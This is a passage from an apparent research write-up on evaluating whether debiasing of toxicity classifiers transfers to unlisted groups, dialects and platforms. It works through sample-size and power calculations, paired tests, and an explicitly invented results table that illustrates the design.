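Real comments should replace most of the templates. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* describes a way to do this while keeping the control that templates offer. A language model rewrites a real comment to remove every reference to a group, including indirect ones. For example, it changed "born transgender" to "born left-handed" in one comment. Automatic filters discard poor rewrites, and human raters check that the rest are fluent, no longer mention the group and should keep the original's label. If the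 original scores much higher than the rewrite, the reference to the group is probably the reason.

The test also has to report missed abuse for every held-out group, at several thresholds. A useful check is to lower the debiased classifier's threshold until it catches as much abuse overall as the original, and then compare their false positive rates. If its advantage disappears, the fix mainly made the classifier more lenient. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) divides the test comments into 16 cells, one for each combination of eight groups and two labels, and reports the lowest accuracy in any cell. A classifier that clears harmless comments about a group but misses the abuse can't score well on this measure.

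For dialect, the test needs a random sample of posts, with speakers of African American English deciding which posts are in the dialect and which are toxic.

Finally, the test itself should be checked. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. Here, that would mean comparing classifiers trained from different seeds, all without debiasing. The paper also uses equivalence tests, in which researchers decide in advance how small a difference must be to count as no difference. This matters for negative results, because a small test can easily miss transfer that exists.

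### How many texts the test needs

Suppose debiasing lowers the false positive rate for a held-out group from 10% to 7%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and at most a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. If each classifier scores its own random sample of harmless texts, the number needed per classifier is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

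where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% limit and 0.84 to 80% power. With p₁ = 0.10 and p₂ = 0.07, the terms in square brackets are 0.0900 and 0.0651, and the result is about 1,350 texts per classifier, or 2,700 in all.

It is usually better to have both classifiers score the same texts. Some harmless comments are hard for almost any classifier and others are easy, so the two sets of errors tend to overlap. Comparing the classifiers text by text removes this shared variation. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives the formula for paired scores, which subtracts a term from the square brackets:

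2r √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here r is the correlation between the two classifiers' decisions. With r = 0.5, the term is 0.077, and the number of texts falls by about half:

| Design | Harmless texts needed |
|---|---|
| Different texts for each classifier | about 2,700 (1,350 each) |
| Same texts, r = 0 | about 1,350 |
| Same texts, r = 0.5 | about 685 |
| Same texts, and the fix removes false alarms without adding any | about 250 |

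For 1,000 harmless texts, r = 0.5 means that both classifiers flag 45, only the original flags 55, and only the debiased one flags 25. The 80 texts on which they disagree contain all the information about which classifier is better. McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe as the standard test for such data, uses only the disagreements:

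χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the numbers of texts that only one of the classifiers gets right. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For the 83 toxic comments that only the original classifier of Garg and colleagues caught and the 20 that only the debiased one caught, χ² is 38.5, so chance in the choice of comments can't explain the loss. But the test compares two particular classifiers, and only repeated training can show how much the result depends on the seed.

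The test set of Zhou and colleagues has 602 tweets, but only about 293 of them are non-toxic, fewer than half of the 685 required. With 293 texts and r = 0.5, the chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 7% is about 45%. If each classifier were tested on different texts, the chance would be about 26%.

Small tests also exaggerate the effects they find, because only an unusually large difference reaches statistical significance. Card and colleagues describe a classifier that is 2 percentage points more accurate than another and agrees with it on 90% of texts. A test with 500 texts detects the difference only about a quarter of the time, and when it does, it overstates the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. A test with 2,000 texts detects it nearly 80% of the time and then overstates it by a factor of 1.1 on average.

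Researchers can't pair comments when they compare errors on real comments about two different groups, since each group has its own comments. In *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, Ethayarajh (2020) calculates that, under worst-case assumptions, a test needs more than 11,903 examples to establish a 5-point gap between two equally large groups with 95% confidence. The formula above gives about 3,100 in total for the same gap, even with error rates near 50%, where chance variation is greatest.

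These numbers hold only if the texts are independent. Sentences made from the same template are not, and neither are comments from the same conversation. In one reading test that Miller examined, accounting for questions that shared a passage roughly tripled the standard error. An increase like that would require nine times as many texts. A set of 77,000 template sentences can therefore contain much less information than its size suggests.

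Language models used as moderators can give different answers to the same prompt, which adds another source of noise. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, warns that one model's score can change between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller recommends averaging several answers to each prompt or, for one-word answers, using the probability the model assigns to each answer.

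About 700 harmless comments per group is realistic for the groups that researchers study most. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) uses 1,000 Civil Comments prompts that mention Black people and 1,000 that mention white people, and 29.4% of the total are labelled toxic. If the toxic ones are evenly divided, that leaves about 700 harmless comments per group. But at the rate in Surana's sample, researchers would have to search about 165,000 comments to find 685 that mention Jewish people, and more to find 685 harmless ones. At the rate in Schäfer and colleagues' test set, the same search for disabilities other than mental illness would cover almost 900,000 comments. For groups mentioned this rarely, researchers would have to look in communities where people discuss those groups.

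### What the results could look like

The invented results below show why the test needs so many parts. Each cell is a percentage of 700 texts. "Direct debiasing" means adding the held-out groups to the list and, for the second platform, debiasing on that platform's comments. The other classifiers in the second-platform rows were fine-tuned there without further debiasing, so "no fix" in those rows is ordinary transfer.

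| Test texts | No fix | Local patch | Flags less | Real transfer | Direct debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed groups, harmless texts flagged | 20 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Held-out groups, harmless texts flagged | 18 | 17 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Held-out groups, abuse missed | 25 | 25 | 48 | 26 | 27 |
| Second platform, held-out groups, harmless texts flagged | 24 | 23 | 11 | 16 | 9 |
| Second platform, held-out groups, abuse missed | 30 | 31 | 55 | 31 | 32 |
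| Dialect, harmless posts flagged | 16 | 18 | 7 | 15 | 17 |
| Dialect, abuse missed | 28 | 27 | 50 | 28 | 27 |

The local patch has the lowest false positive rate of the three fixes on listed groups, so a test on those groups alone would rank it first. But its transfer to held-out groups is only 1/11, or 9%.

The classifier that flags less has a transfer of 91%, the highest of the three, and the fewest false alarms on dialect and on the second platform. However, it misses 48% of the abuse aimed at held-out groups, compared with 25% without a fix. If a study reported only false positive rates, this classifier would look like the best choice.

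The classifier whose fix transfers looks slightly worse than the patch on listed groups. On held-out groups, it achieves 73% of the improvement that listing them would bring, and it misses almost no additional abuse. On the second platform, it flags 16% of harmless texts. If a classifier trained only on that platform flagged 27%, the total improvement would be 11 points, but only 8 would come from debiasing and the other 3 from ordinary transfer.

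The result on dialect is inconclusive. The fall from 16% to 15% is a difference of seven posts. If the same posts were scored before and after the fix, and the two sets of results correlate at r = 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of almost 4 points to a rise of almost 2. If the researchers had decided in advance to count a change of less than 3 points as no transfer, they would need more posts to conclude that the fix doesn't help speakers of the dialect, because the interval includes falls of more than 3 points.
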